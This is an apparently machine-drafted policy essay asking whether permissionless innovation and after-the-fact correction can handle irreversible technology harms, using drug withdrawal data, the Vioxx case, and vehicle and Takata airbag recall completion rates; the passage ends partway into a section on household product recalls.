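# Whether after-the-fact correction works for irreversible and catastrophic technology harms

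## How technology harms are supposed to be fixed afterwards

Permissionless innovation is the policy default under which anyone may release a new technology without prior approval, and society deals with any harms when they appear. The phrase became common in debates about the internet, where entrepreneurs could start a service without first asking a regulator. Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, made it a rule for technology in general in *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. The revised edition (Thierer, 2016) puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrain an invention. Unless that person can make a compelling case that the invention will seriously harm society, work on it should continue, and any problems that develop "can be addressed later".

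Thierer is most concrete about how harms would be fixed later when he discusses the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections. Privacy suits and Peeping Tom laws would deal with snooping as it occurs. Existing federal safety rules would cover dangerous products, lawsuits would follow the first sign of a defect, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would pursue companies that broke their promises. All of this is after-the-fact correction, which means what people do once harm has appeared, including warnings, recalls, withdrawals, lawsuits, new rules and repairs. Relying on it is somewhat at odds with Thierer's own history of the internet. He doubts that today's internet would exist without Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what travels over their networks. So in his best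 example of allowing innovation by default, Congress had deliberately removed one of the tools for correcting harm later.

The alternative is ex ante regulation, meaning licences, tests, bans and other rules that apply before release. Its usual justification is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require restraint before anyone has proved a harm. Thierer defines it as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers can prove they will cause no harm. Some people do hold this strong version. The Wingspread statement, which environmentalists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The weak version is much less demanding. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone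 could accept that and still want most products to go on sale without a permit. Thierer himself allows some precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, so the disagreement is mostly about what the default should be and who has to prove what.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Thierer took the theory behind his default from Aaron Wildavsky, a Berkeley political scientist who wrote about risk from the 1970s until his death in 1993. Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written within days of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that this demand amounts to a ban on new things, because nobody can know in advance how they will turn out. First models are unreliable, and later ones improve because people found the faults in the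 first. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more existing errors remain uncorrected. A regulator can't rule out the dangers one at a time either, because the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred.

Nine years later Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, developed this into a theory of two strategies. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it. Resilience means learning from harm after it happens and recovering. The choice between them depends largely on what each requires, which Wildavsky and his son Adam set out in an article for the economics website Econlib. To anticipate well, people have to know what kind of harm is coming, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires none of that foresight, but it does require a large stock of general-purpose resources (wealth,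 knowledge, organisation, energy, communications) that people can use on unforeseen problems. A society that spends heavily on guarding against predicted hazards has less left to deal with unexpected ones.

The argument is strongest on opportunity costs, which are hard to see. Thierer's example is the ban on commercial use of the internet, which lasted until the early 1990s. A 1982 Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook warned students that sending commercial email over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was antisocial and illegal. The rule was presumably well meant, and people saw what it had prevented only after the government dropped it and online commerce took off. Forbidding a technology can also make people less safe, since that technology might have removed an older and worse danger.

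Trial and error also uncovers information that forecasting does not. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes a society in which very many people take small steps into the unknown. Some are harmed, but the danger becomes apparent before everyone has committed to a single response. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a longer and more critical review, highlights what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, under which the stability of the whole depends on its parts taking risks, and a system that protects every part loses the ability to adapt. According to Short, Wildavsky would choose anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. He thought preventive action could easily do more harm than good if they met only one of these conditions.

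Short did not think Wildavsky's argument settled the matter. Many hazards are discovered through scientific study and monitoring rather than through use, and he credits part of the improvement in public health to governments that were more active than Wildavsky would have liked. He also thought it wishful to suppose that a company's short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. The people harmed by an error are often not the people who gain from the trial, and an argument about net benefit does little to address their losses.

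The conditions that Wildavsky himself attached to the theory matter more for irreversible harm. Short notes that backup parts and competing suppliers protect a system only while they fail independently of one another. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because he preferred a society that spread its risks. He also conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload it, and that someone should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) thought that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if the world were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. The theory is therefore about errors that are many,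 small and separate, and readers who cite it for every technology leave out its conditions.

### Three premises

In an online exchange, Thierer recommended Wildavsky's books to Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, and said he meant to extend the framework to AI risks. Crawford largely agreed with the approach. His one reservation was that catastrophic errors have to be prevented in the first place, and that there is no way to learn or recover from an existential one, which threatens humanity's survival. He said that the worse the risk is, the more analysis and planning must come first.

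That is the sharpest case, and there are less dramatic ways for correction to fail. They are easier to tell apart if one writes the case for correcting afterwards as an argument with three premises:

1. The harm is observable. People notice it, and can tell what is causing it, while acting still helps.
2. The harm is bounded. Whatever builds up before anyone acts is small enough for society to absorb.
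3. The harm is fixable. Someone can stop the source, and can undo the damage or make it good.

If all three conditions hold, releasing a technology first and fixing its harms later is usually worth the risk, because any loss would be limited and repairable, and the release provides knowledge that no forecast could have supplied.

After-the-fact correction assumes that a harm can be observed, is small, and can be repaired. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other hazards, explain why environmental threats strain each assumption. Observation can take a very long time. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. During such a wait, a harm that began small and repairable may become large and irreparable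 without anyone knowing.

Where the second premise fails, everyone may understand at once what went wrong, but this doesn't help because the error has already affected the whole globe. Failure of the third premise is less serious than it sounds. Morone and Woodhouse mention drinking-water aquifers that take centuries to regenerate after contamination. A country that ruins one aquifer has lost it for any practical purpose, but it can still learn from the error by protecting the rest. The same reasoning does not apply to the ozone layer, since there is only one.

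None of this shows that precaution would have done better. A licence or a test can stop a harm only if someone foresees it, so Wildavsky's point about how much anticipation requires still holds where resilience has failed. Some dangers may defeat both strategies. But when a premise behind resilience fails, we can no longer presume that waiting does little harm, and the comparison then depends on probabilities and on the losses restraint would cause.

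Morone and Woodhouse expected to find botched regulation and severe damage, but found that none of the technologies they studied had produced a catastrophe in the United States. At Three Mile Island, the average dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of their yearly background radiation. Morone and Woodhouse allowed that this record might be luck, or that some of the damage had yet to surface. But they also found regulators and engineers who had put protections in place to limit the damage from failures, assumed the worst in some cases, and tested for harm without waiting for experience to reveal it. Anyone who cites the good record as evidence for after-the-fact correction has to discount whatever part of it came from these precautions, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that part.

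### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of Aston University's Technology Policy Unit, argued that society can control a technology easily only while it does not yet know what to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why. Early on, the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after people have built it into products, deployed it at scale and arranged their work and habits around it. By then, its harms are clear enough to show which controls would be desirable, but firms, workers and customers with an interest in keeping the technology obstruct those controls.

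Both sides of the permission debate can draw on this. The first half restates Wildavsky's complaint about forecasting, and the second half is a problem for anyone who plans to wait. The same article also describes a related mechanism from fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows how large a catch is sustainable, and political pressure settles the doubt in favour of a larger one. More knowledge does not necessarily solve this, because interested parties will interpret any remaining doubt in their own favour.

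*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, and finds it less disabling in practice than Collingridge's starkest statement would suggest. New technologies often cause harm in ways that are already understood. Chemists know what an engine's exhaust does even if the engine is new, for example, so regulators can act without understanding everything about the engine. They still usually act late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. Controls then catch up. According to the article's estimates, tighter rules helped reduce yearly American deaths from the pollution of coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. That was a success for correction, though it came too late for the people who had already died.

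Civil aviation and nuclear power also have good safety records, for a different reason. Nobody can calculate every way a reactor might fail, so here too the precautions come first. Engineers build in several layers of protection, and a small number of technically competent organisations run the plants. The harder cases in the article involve newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an invention, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. The pattern of success in which control lags and then catches up is tolerable only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly during the lag.

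Collingridge's own remedy was for engineers and planners to keep technologies flexible, introduce them in small increments and limit the damage from mistakes. People could then still change course once they had learned more.

### Five steps

To correct a harm after the fact, people have to notice it, trace it to its cause, decide what to do, reach every unit of the product, and repair the damage. Each step mostly has to wait for the one before it, so delays add up, and if an early step fails, skill at the later ones is useless.

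Noticing a harm depends partly on attention. Morone and Woodhouse counted more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use in the United States and thought the number alone might interfere with monitoring. Tracing a harm to its source depends on how distinctive it is. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a rare disease and one of the few cancers that had increased dramatically, which made the link easier to find. Even so, it took more than a quarter of a century to establish that asbestos was to blame. By contrast, most careful estimates they cite attribute only 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths to chemicals and air and water pollution combined. A single compound responsible for a small part of that share would be very hard to identify.

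Deciding how to respond to a harm can be slow even when people know immediately what happened and where. In 1981 an electrical fault started a fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, and spread toxic soot through the building and into the streets. According to Lee Clarke's study of the accident, which Short reviews, more than twenty organisations fought over what the problem was and who should deal with it, until three agencies were left with responsibility for the building and the people who had been inside. Formal risk assessment began only after long negotiation. Clarke notes that the soot would have stayed in the mechanical room if the state had not exempted itself from a fire code that required sealed ventilation shafts.

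A product is recallable if its supplier can still stop its use everywhere. Reaching every unit is easy for a power station and close to impossible for a pesticide already in the soil. When a supplier has to track down units one by one, the key measure is the completion rate, the share of recalled units that owners or dealers repair, return or destroy.

Repair can mean restoring what was lost or only compensating for it, and courts mostly compensate. Wildavsky admired the older law of personal injury as a resilient institution because it fitted the remedy to the harm in each case, and he complained that strict liability had turned it into a form of regulation. Short replied that the law had not worked well in either role, because it had neither deterred companies from causing injuries that stay hidden for years nor assured victims of compensation in proportion to their harm.

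### What delay does to the size of a harm

The correction delay is the time from the first harm until someone stops its source, and it covers the first four steps. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows in the meantime. The arithmetic below illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose the number of people or machines exposed doubles every T days, and correction takes D days. By the time the source stops, exposure has grown by a factor of 2^(D/T).

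| Doubling time T | Growth with a 30-day delay | Growth with a 15-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 30 days | 2 | 1.4 |
| 7 days | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 day | about 1.07 billion | 32,768 |

If harm doubles every year, a month's delay adds about 6 per cent, and an agency that worked twice as fast would hardly change the outcome. If harm doubles every day, the formula gives an increase by a factor of about a billion, but it stops applying once the harm has reached everything it can affect. For example, a fault that starts in one of a million vulnerable machines and doubles its reach daily will affect all of them after about twenty days. A correction on day thirty would come ten days too late to protect any. Halving the delay would still save most of the machines, since the fault would have reached only about 33,000 by day fifteen.

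How much a harm grows before it is stopped depends only on the ratio of D, the delay before anyone stops it, to T, its doubling time, so a slow harm can grow as much as a fast one. If a pesticide's use doubles every five years and its dangers take twenty-five years to establish, its use grows by a factor of 32 before anyone stops it. A harm that doubles daily grows by the same factor in five days.

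How much of the harm lasts depends on two more quantities: u, the share of exposed units that nobody reaches, and r, the share of reached units whose damage nobody can repair. If X units are exposed when the source stops, the number with lasting harm is X × (u + (1 − u) × r). For example, if a product has 1,000 units in use at the first harm and that number doubles every 30 days, a 30-day delay makes X 2,000. A recall with a completion rate of 70 per cent misses 600 of them. If a tenth of the other 1,400 are beyond repair, the lasting total is 740, or 37 per cent. A faster recall would reduce the number of units exposed but not the percentage with lasting harm, which falls only if the supplier can find more of the units or someone learns to repair more of the damage.

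Cases that a clean-up misses matter more when the harm copies itself, as an infection or a computer worm does. If a clean-up reaches 99 per cent of cases but the remaining 1 per cent keeps spreading at the old rate, the harm returns to its former level in fewer than seven doublings, which takes less than a week if it doubles daily.

D and T are independent in the model, but probably not in reality. A fault that strikes thousands of people in a week is hard to overlook, while one that adds a few cases a year to a common disease can go unnoticed for decades. The first step therefore tends to be quicker for fast harms than in the table, and slower for slow ones. There is less reason to expect this of the later steps, because an agency's meetings and a manufacturer's recall letters take about as long however quickly the harm is doubling.

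## How long it takes to withdraw a harmful drug

Prescription drugs are the best place to measure how long people take to notice a harm, trace it to its cause and decide what to do. Doctors publish dated reports of suspected side effects, regulators list the products they have removed, and a withdrawal marks a decision. Stopping the harm after that is fairly easy because patients need fresh supplies from a pharmacist, so most of the delay comes from noticing, tracing and deciding.

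### From first report to first withdrawal

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson compiled a much larger record of drug withdrawals than anyone had before. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases for drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of suspected side effects, leaving out herbal and over-the-counter products and drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462 products, they looked for the dates of the launch, the first published report of the side effect, and the first withdrawal in any country.

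| Interval | Median, all 462 drugs (middle half) | Median, launched after 1960 (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The two shorter intervals don't add up to the longest one because all three are medians, which don't generally add. Even the better figure of three years is a significant delay when a product's use is growing. If the number of users doubles every year, it grows eightfold in the three years it takes to decide.

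Withdrawal times look much shorter for drugs launched after 1960, partly because the search ended in 2014. A drug launched in 2000 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within about fourteen years. Slower withdrawals had not yet happened and so are missing from the count, which lowers the medians for recent drugs.

Even with that bias in its favour, the interval from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently among drugs launched after 1960, although the time until someone reported a problem did. Drugs whose side effects came to light quickly did not leave the market any sooner after the report. Onakpoya and colleagues do note one improvement: from 1985 onwards, over 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. Still, detecting harm earlier seems to have done little to speed up withdrawal once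 the harm is reported.

One reason is that the evidence is often weak. For 71 per cent of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe one patient or a few. The share fell from 85 per cent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 per cent for those launched since 2000, though there were only 26 drugs in the later group. A case report can establish the cause when a patient collapses minutes after an injection, but usually it can only raise a suspicion, and often nobody follows it up. Researchers traced 63 suspected reactions from case reports in five medical journals and found that 52 had received no further detailed evaluation.

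The true correction delay is longer than these medians. It starts with the first harm, but the data start with the first publication. Onakpoya and colleagues think this gap is too small to matter, but estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90 per cent of serious reactions suggest otherwise. The delay also continues after the first withdrawal, which stops the harm in only one country. Companies or regulators withdrew just 43 of the 462 drugs (9.3 per cent) worldwide, and 179 in a single country. Some of those 179 may never have been sold anywhere else, since nobody has full data on where each drug was licensed.

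Drugs often stay on the market for years after the first reported death. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs for which a regulator or company gave deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 per cent were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 15 per cent in the second year, and 47 per cent later. The wait averaged four years when the deaths occurred at normal doses and thirteen when they came from overdoses, which a regulator may blame on misuse. Here too, the interval between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten over sixty years.

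At least sixteen of the 95 drugs stayed on sale in some countries after others had withdrawn them. The painkiller metamizole shows how uneven the process can be. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995, then withdrew it a second time in 1999. India did not ban it until 2013, and other countries kept it with a changed label.

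### Why trials miss rare reactions

Serious side effects can turn up years after a drug's launch, largely because trials before launch can miss rare reactions by chance. If a reaction strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that all n patients in a trial escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if none of the n patients has the reaction, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommend this "rule of three" for judging a drug's safety when no cases of a reaction have been seen.

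How reassuring that is depends on n, which has been falling. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted how many people had taken each one before approval. The yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. The table applies the rule to 900 people, three medians from the same study, and a much larger hypothetical trial.

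| People who took the drug before approval | Upper limit if none had the reaction | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (median, rare-disease drugs) | 1 in 111 | 97% |
| 900 | 1 in 300 | 91% |
| 1,787 (median, other drugs) | 1 in 596 | 84% |
| 9,772 (median, vaccines) | 1 in 3,257 | 38% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

So if a reaction doesn't appear in 900 patients, we can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than 1 in 300. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial of that size, yet if a million people then take the drug, about a hundred of them will suffer it. A trial of 30,000 would probably include a case, but patients who need the drug would wait longer for it, and some might die waiting. For a rare disease, there may not be 30,000 patients to recruit. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the shrinking numbers of trial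 patients to more drugs for rare diseases and narrow groups of patients, and to faster routes to approval.

The rule is also optimistic because it assumes the trial patients resemble later users and the reaction appears while patients are being monitored. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, notes that the same calculation applies to subgroups. If only 90 of the 900 patients were over 75, the limit for that age group is 1 in 30.

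Trials can also be too short to reveal a harm, and adding patients does little to help if the harm emerges only after the trial ends. Under an international guideline dating from 1994, at least 100 patients should take a long-term drug for a year before it is approved. If none of them has a reaction that takes a year to develop, the reaction could still affect as many as 1 in 33 patients. Picato, a gel for a skin condition caused by sun damage, is an extreme case. In its maker's trials 1,165 people used it, none of them for longer than three days. The EU approved it in 2012, and it left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to skin cancer. Bouwman and colleagues say the trials missed the risk because people used the gel so briefly.

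### Warnings after approval

Picato was the only one of the 498 medicines withdrawn for safety reasons, according to the official letters. Companies gave commercial reasons for withdrawing another 41. Such explanations aren't always reliable. When European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because of liver damage, its manufacturer said it had acted for commercial reasons. But even if a few of the 41 were withdrawn over safety, withdrawal is a rare form of correction. Regulators usually leave a drug on the market and change what they tell doctors about it.

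*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 new cancer drugs to which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. This kind of approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must confirm the benefit later. By April 2025 the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs (69 per cent), and the median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years. Nearly all of these 36 drugs received new warnings. Six received a boxed warning, the most severe kind, and two left the market for safety reasons.

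These figures don't show that early approval was to blame, since there was no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval. They do suggest that looking for harm helps to find it. Of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had required safety analyses as part of the follow-up studies, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the agency may have asked for those analyses when it was already worried.

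A drug's serious risks can take many years to discover. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) compares the successive labels of 37 cancer drugs that had been on sale in the United States for at least ten years. The average label listed about five serious warnings at approval and between eight and nine a decade later. For 81 per cent of the drugs, at least one new warning appeared five or more years after approval, and for 24 per cent one appeared after more than ten. Only two drugs received a new boxed warning that late, and new warnings became less frequent over time.

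These results count in favor of trial and error. Doctors kept using valuable drugs while regulators corrected the instructions, and no forecast would have produced the knowledge behind those corrections. But a warning helps only if doctors and patients act on it, and the best-known withdrawal of the period shows that they don't always do so.

### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Most of the dates below come from *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing held seven weeks after the drug's withdrawal.

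- May 1999: The FDA approves rofecoxib. About 5,000 patients have taken it in trials.
- March 2000: Merck completes VIGOR, a trial of some 8,000 arthritis patients that compares rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller.
- June 2000: Merck gives the FDA the results, which include about five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib.
- February 2001: An FDA advisory committee discusses the trial.
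- April 2002: The label changes to describe the heart risk.
- September 2004: A trial of rofecoxib against a placebo confirms the risk, and Merck withdraws the drug worldwide.

It took thirteen months from Vioxx's approval to notice the harm, and another four years and three months to trace it to the drug and decide on withdrawal. Even then, Merck made the decision. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), published on the day of the withdrawal, confirms that the agency had not required it.

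One reason rofecoxib took so long to withdraw was that the early evidence had two possible explanations. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reports that 0.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib in the VIGOR trial had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent on naproxen. With roughly 4,000 patients in each group, that is about 20 heart attacks against 4. Either rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, and Merck preferred the second explanation. The trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the matter. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the senators that a placebo would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in untreated pain. She also said that a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no extra risk after fourteen months.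 In the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, the difference from placebo began to show only at eighteen months.

So there was real doubt about the cause, and the FDA was waiting for trials that could resolve it. Critics thought the agency already knew enough to act. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, testified that one large study in 2002 had found twice the risk of heart attack at high doses and that another had found no effect from naproxen. He wanted the agency to ban the high dose, and said the new label had not changed how often doctors prescribed it. Merck kept promoting the drug, and about two million people were taking it when the company withdrew it.

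Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. Graham used his study of patients in a large health plan to estimate that it caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the higher risks from Merck's trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases. He thought 30 to 40 per cent of these were fatal, which implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Kweder reported that FDA reviewers had questioned the design and statistical modelling of Graham's study. The cardiologist Eric Topol estimated up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes.

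The largest figure, a potential 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, appears in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that all 80 million people who ever took the drug had the same excess risk as patients in a long trial, 16 events per 1,000. This is almost certainly too high, because many people took rofecoxib briefly for acute or menstrual pain, and in the paper's British data the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use. Even by the lowest estimate, however, a drug that had passed review caused very large harm.

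That British study was mainly meant to find out whether anyone could have known sooner. Ordinary reporting systems are bad at detecting an increase in a common illness, because a doctor who treats a 74-year-old for a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the medical records of patients who had taken rofecoxib. They compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. The association was statistically significant with the first two years of data, while a more conventional comparison with other patients needed three years.

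That would have been a real gain, but two years after the British launch was May 2001, eleven months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. The records could have helped to settle the dispute about naproxen, but they would not have been the first warning. The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to examine, whereas anyone screening thousands of drugs against thousands of illnesses would have had to sort this signal from many false ones.

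### What the drug record can show about other technologies

Both Onakpoya studies include only withdrawn drugs, so they are a poor guide to drugs in general. The FDA's withdrawals amount to less than 2 per cent of its new approvals between 1950 and 2011. The samples leave out harms that a new warning brought under control, which makes correction look slower than it is. They also leave out harms that nobody has traced to a drug, which makes it look better. We can't tell from these data which omission matters more.

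A long interval isn't always a failure. These studies measure from the first report, when the evidence is often one doctor's suspicion, and a regulator who acted on every such report would remove many good drugs. Some withdrawals were probably mistakes. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, left the market after reports of deaths and came back with safeguards once regulators judged that its benefits outweighed the risk. Other withdrawals were plainly right. In New Zealand, deaths from asthma fell markedly after the inhaled drug fenoterol was withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues propose that regulators suspend a drug temporarily while they investigate a death, which would limit the harm from withdrawing a drug too late or by mistake, though patients who depend on the drug would still bear some of that harm.

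The same paper suggests that regulators were often applying the precautionary principle when they withdrew a drug. The evidence usually fell well short of proof, and the company had to show that its product should stay on the market. Thierer would put that burden on the regulator, so a regulator with only a handful of case reports would often have had to wait longer. The medians above therefore come from a system in which regulators could act on weaker evidence than he would require.

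The system also tests products before release, which American law did not always require. In the 1930s a company dissolved the medicine sulfanilamide in a chemical related to antifreeze, and about a hundred children died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring animal tests and safety information before a drug could go on sale. Technologies that nobody reviews before release may therefore start with more harms, and worse ones, than the drugs in these samples did.

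An unreviewed technology might well have a shorter average delay before correction than drugs do, because more of its harms would be obvious. Review removes the crude dangers and leaves the subtle ones, such as a slightly higher rate of heart attacks among elderly people. Recognizing a poison that kills children within days doesn't require a case-crossover study. The drug figures are more useful as a guide to harms that are rare, slow or easy to confuse with something else.

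Most technologies lack the records and reporting rules that help reveal a drug's harms. Doctors record what they prescribe, patients' illnesses are on file, and companies must report unexpected deaths to the regulator within fifteen days. Africa gives some idea of what happens when monitoring is weaker. According to the World Health Organization, only 4 per cent of countries there have even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Onakpoya and colleagues found that African countries withdrew significantly fewer of the drugs studied than countries on other continents did, and usually took longer to do so than countries in Europe or North America. Data from Africa are sparse, and cheap drugs may stay on sale there because the alternatives cost too much. But the products were largely the same as elsewhere, and other countries had already published the warnings.

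## What product recalls reach and what they miss

Cars and space heaters don't get used up as drugs do, so their owners can keep using them for years after others learn they are dangerous. The supplier has to find each unit and persuade its owner to act. Reaching every unit is the fourth step of correction, and American recall statistics are the best measure of it.

### From defect to repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. Drivers' complaints may reveal a fault, but a recall begins only when the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or doesn't meet a federal standard. Two reports describe what happens after a recall begins: *Vehicle Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion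 Rates* (2025).

1. The manufacturer tells NHTSA about the defect within five working days.
2. It writes to the owners by first-class post within 60 days of filing its report. If the repair isn't ready, it sends a provisional notice and writes again later.
3. Owners take their vehicles to a dealer, who repairs them free of charge.
4. The manufacturer reports its progress every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

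Federal law forbids companies to sell a new car or rent out any car that has an open recall, but nothing compels private owners who get a recall letter to bring their cars in for repair.

NHTSA calculates the completion rate as follows:

completion rate = 100 × vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Vehicles that a dealer inspected and found sound count as remedied. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, of which 5,000 are already scrap, and dealers repair 57,000. The completion rate excludes the scrapped cars, so it is 57,000 out of 95,000, or 60 per cent. Manufacturers also report owners they couldn't reach, for instance because the letter came back. If they subtract those owners' vehicles too, the rate leaves out some of the cars that the recall missed, and NHTSA has no way to check.

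By the fifth quarter, about fifteen months after a repair became available, dealers had repaired 60 per cent of the light vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled in 2014–2018, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). The 2025 update covers recalls from 2010 to 2022 and puts the share at 61 per cent, ranging from 52 per cent for 2015 to 69 per cent for 2022. These recalls involved some 336 million vehicles, counting a car once for each recall, so probably over 100 million repairs had not been made by that point.

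| Vehicle recalls | Repaired by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle 0–3 years old (2018–2022) | 84% |
| Oldest vehicle 4–9 years old (2018–2022) | 63% |
| Oldest vehicle 10 or more years old (2018–2022) | 34% |
| Repair available within 60 days (2010–2022) | about 80% |
| Repair available only after a year (2010–2022) | about 50% |

NHTSA reports the rates for the two older groups the other way round, but its own figures by model year indicate that the labels are almost certainly wrong.

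Dealers know who bought their new cars and see those cars again for servicing and warranty work. Older cars change hands, and the addresses on file go out of date. GAO found that owners also weigh the inconvenience of a repair against how dangerous the defect sounds, and that some wrongly expect to pay for it. People on low incomes who move often are less likely to have a current address on file, so recalls probably miss their vehicles disproportionately.

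The effect of waiting for a repair is harder to isolate, because the slowest recalls include the largest one in American history, which was also hampered by how old the cars were.

### Takata

Takata made airbag inflators that could explode, and the danger grew with age and long exposure to heat and humidity. The recall expanded to 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. By September 2023 the defect had caused 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States.

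On 3 November 2015 NHTSA put the manufacturers under a coordinated programme because the recall was too complex for the ordinary process. There weren't enough replacement parts, so the agency prioritised vehicles by age and climate. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, but the vehicle manufacturers were legally responsible for the repairs. Some were very slow at first; by the fifth quarter, for example, Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12.2 per cent of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2 per cent in its others.

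The manufacturers then tried much harder than in a normal recall. They contacted owners at least once a month, lent them cars and sent mechanics to their homes. They also got state motor vehicle departments to send letters, which owners seem to take more seriously than letters from car companies. In January 2024, more than eight years after the order, GAO reported that the companies had repaired almost 80 per cent.

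So a recall can keep reaching people long after the fifth quarter if somebody pays for the effort. The remaining fifth is still perhaps 13 million airbags, if few of the cars have been scrapped. The unrepaired vehicles also tend to be old, with an average model year of 2007 around 2020, and old inflators are the most likely to explode. A completion rate counts every unit as equally dangerous, so here it probably overstates how well the recall worked.

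### Household products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods. Its correction rate is the share of recalled units that are refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives a rate of 65 per cent across 865 cases the agency closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016.

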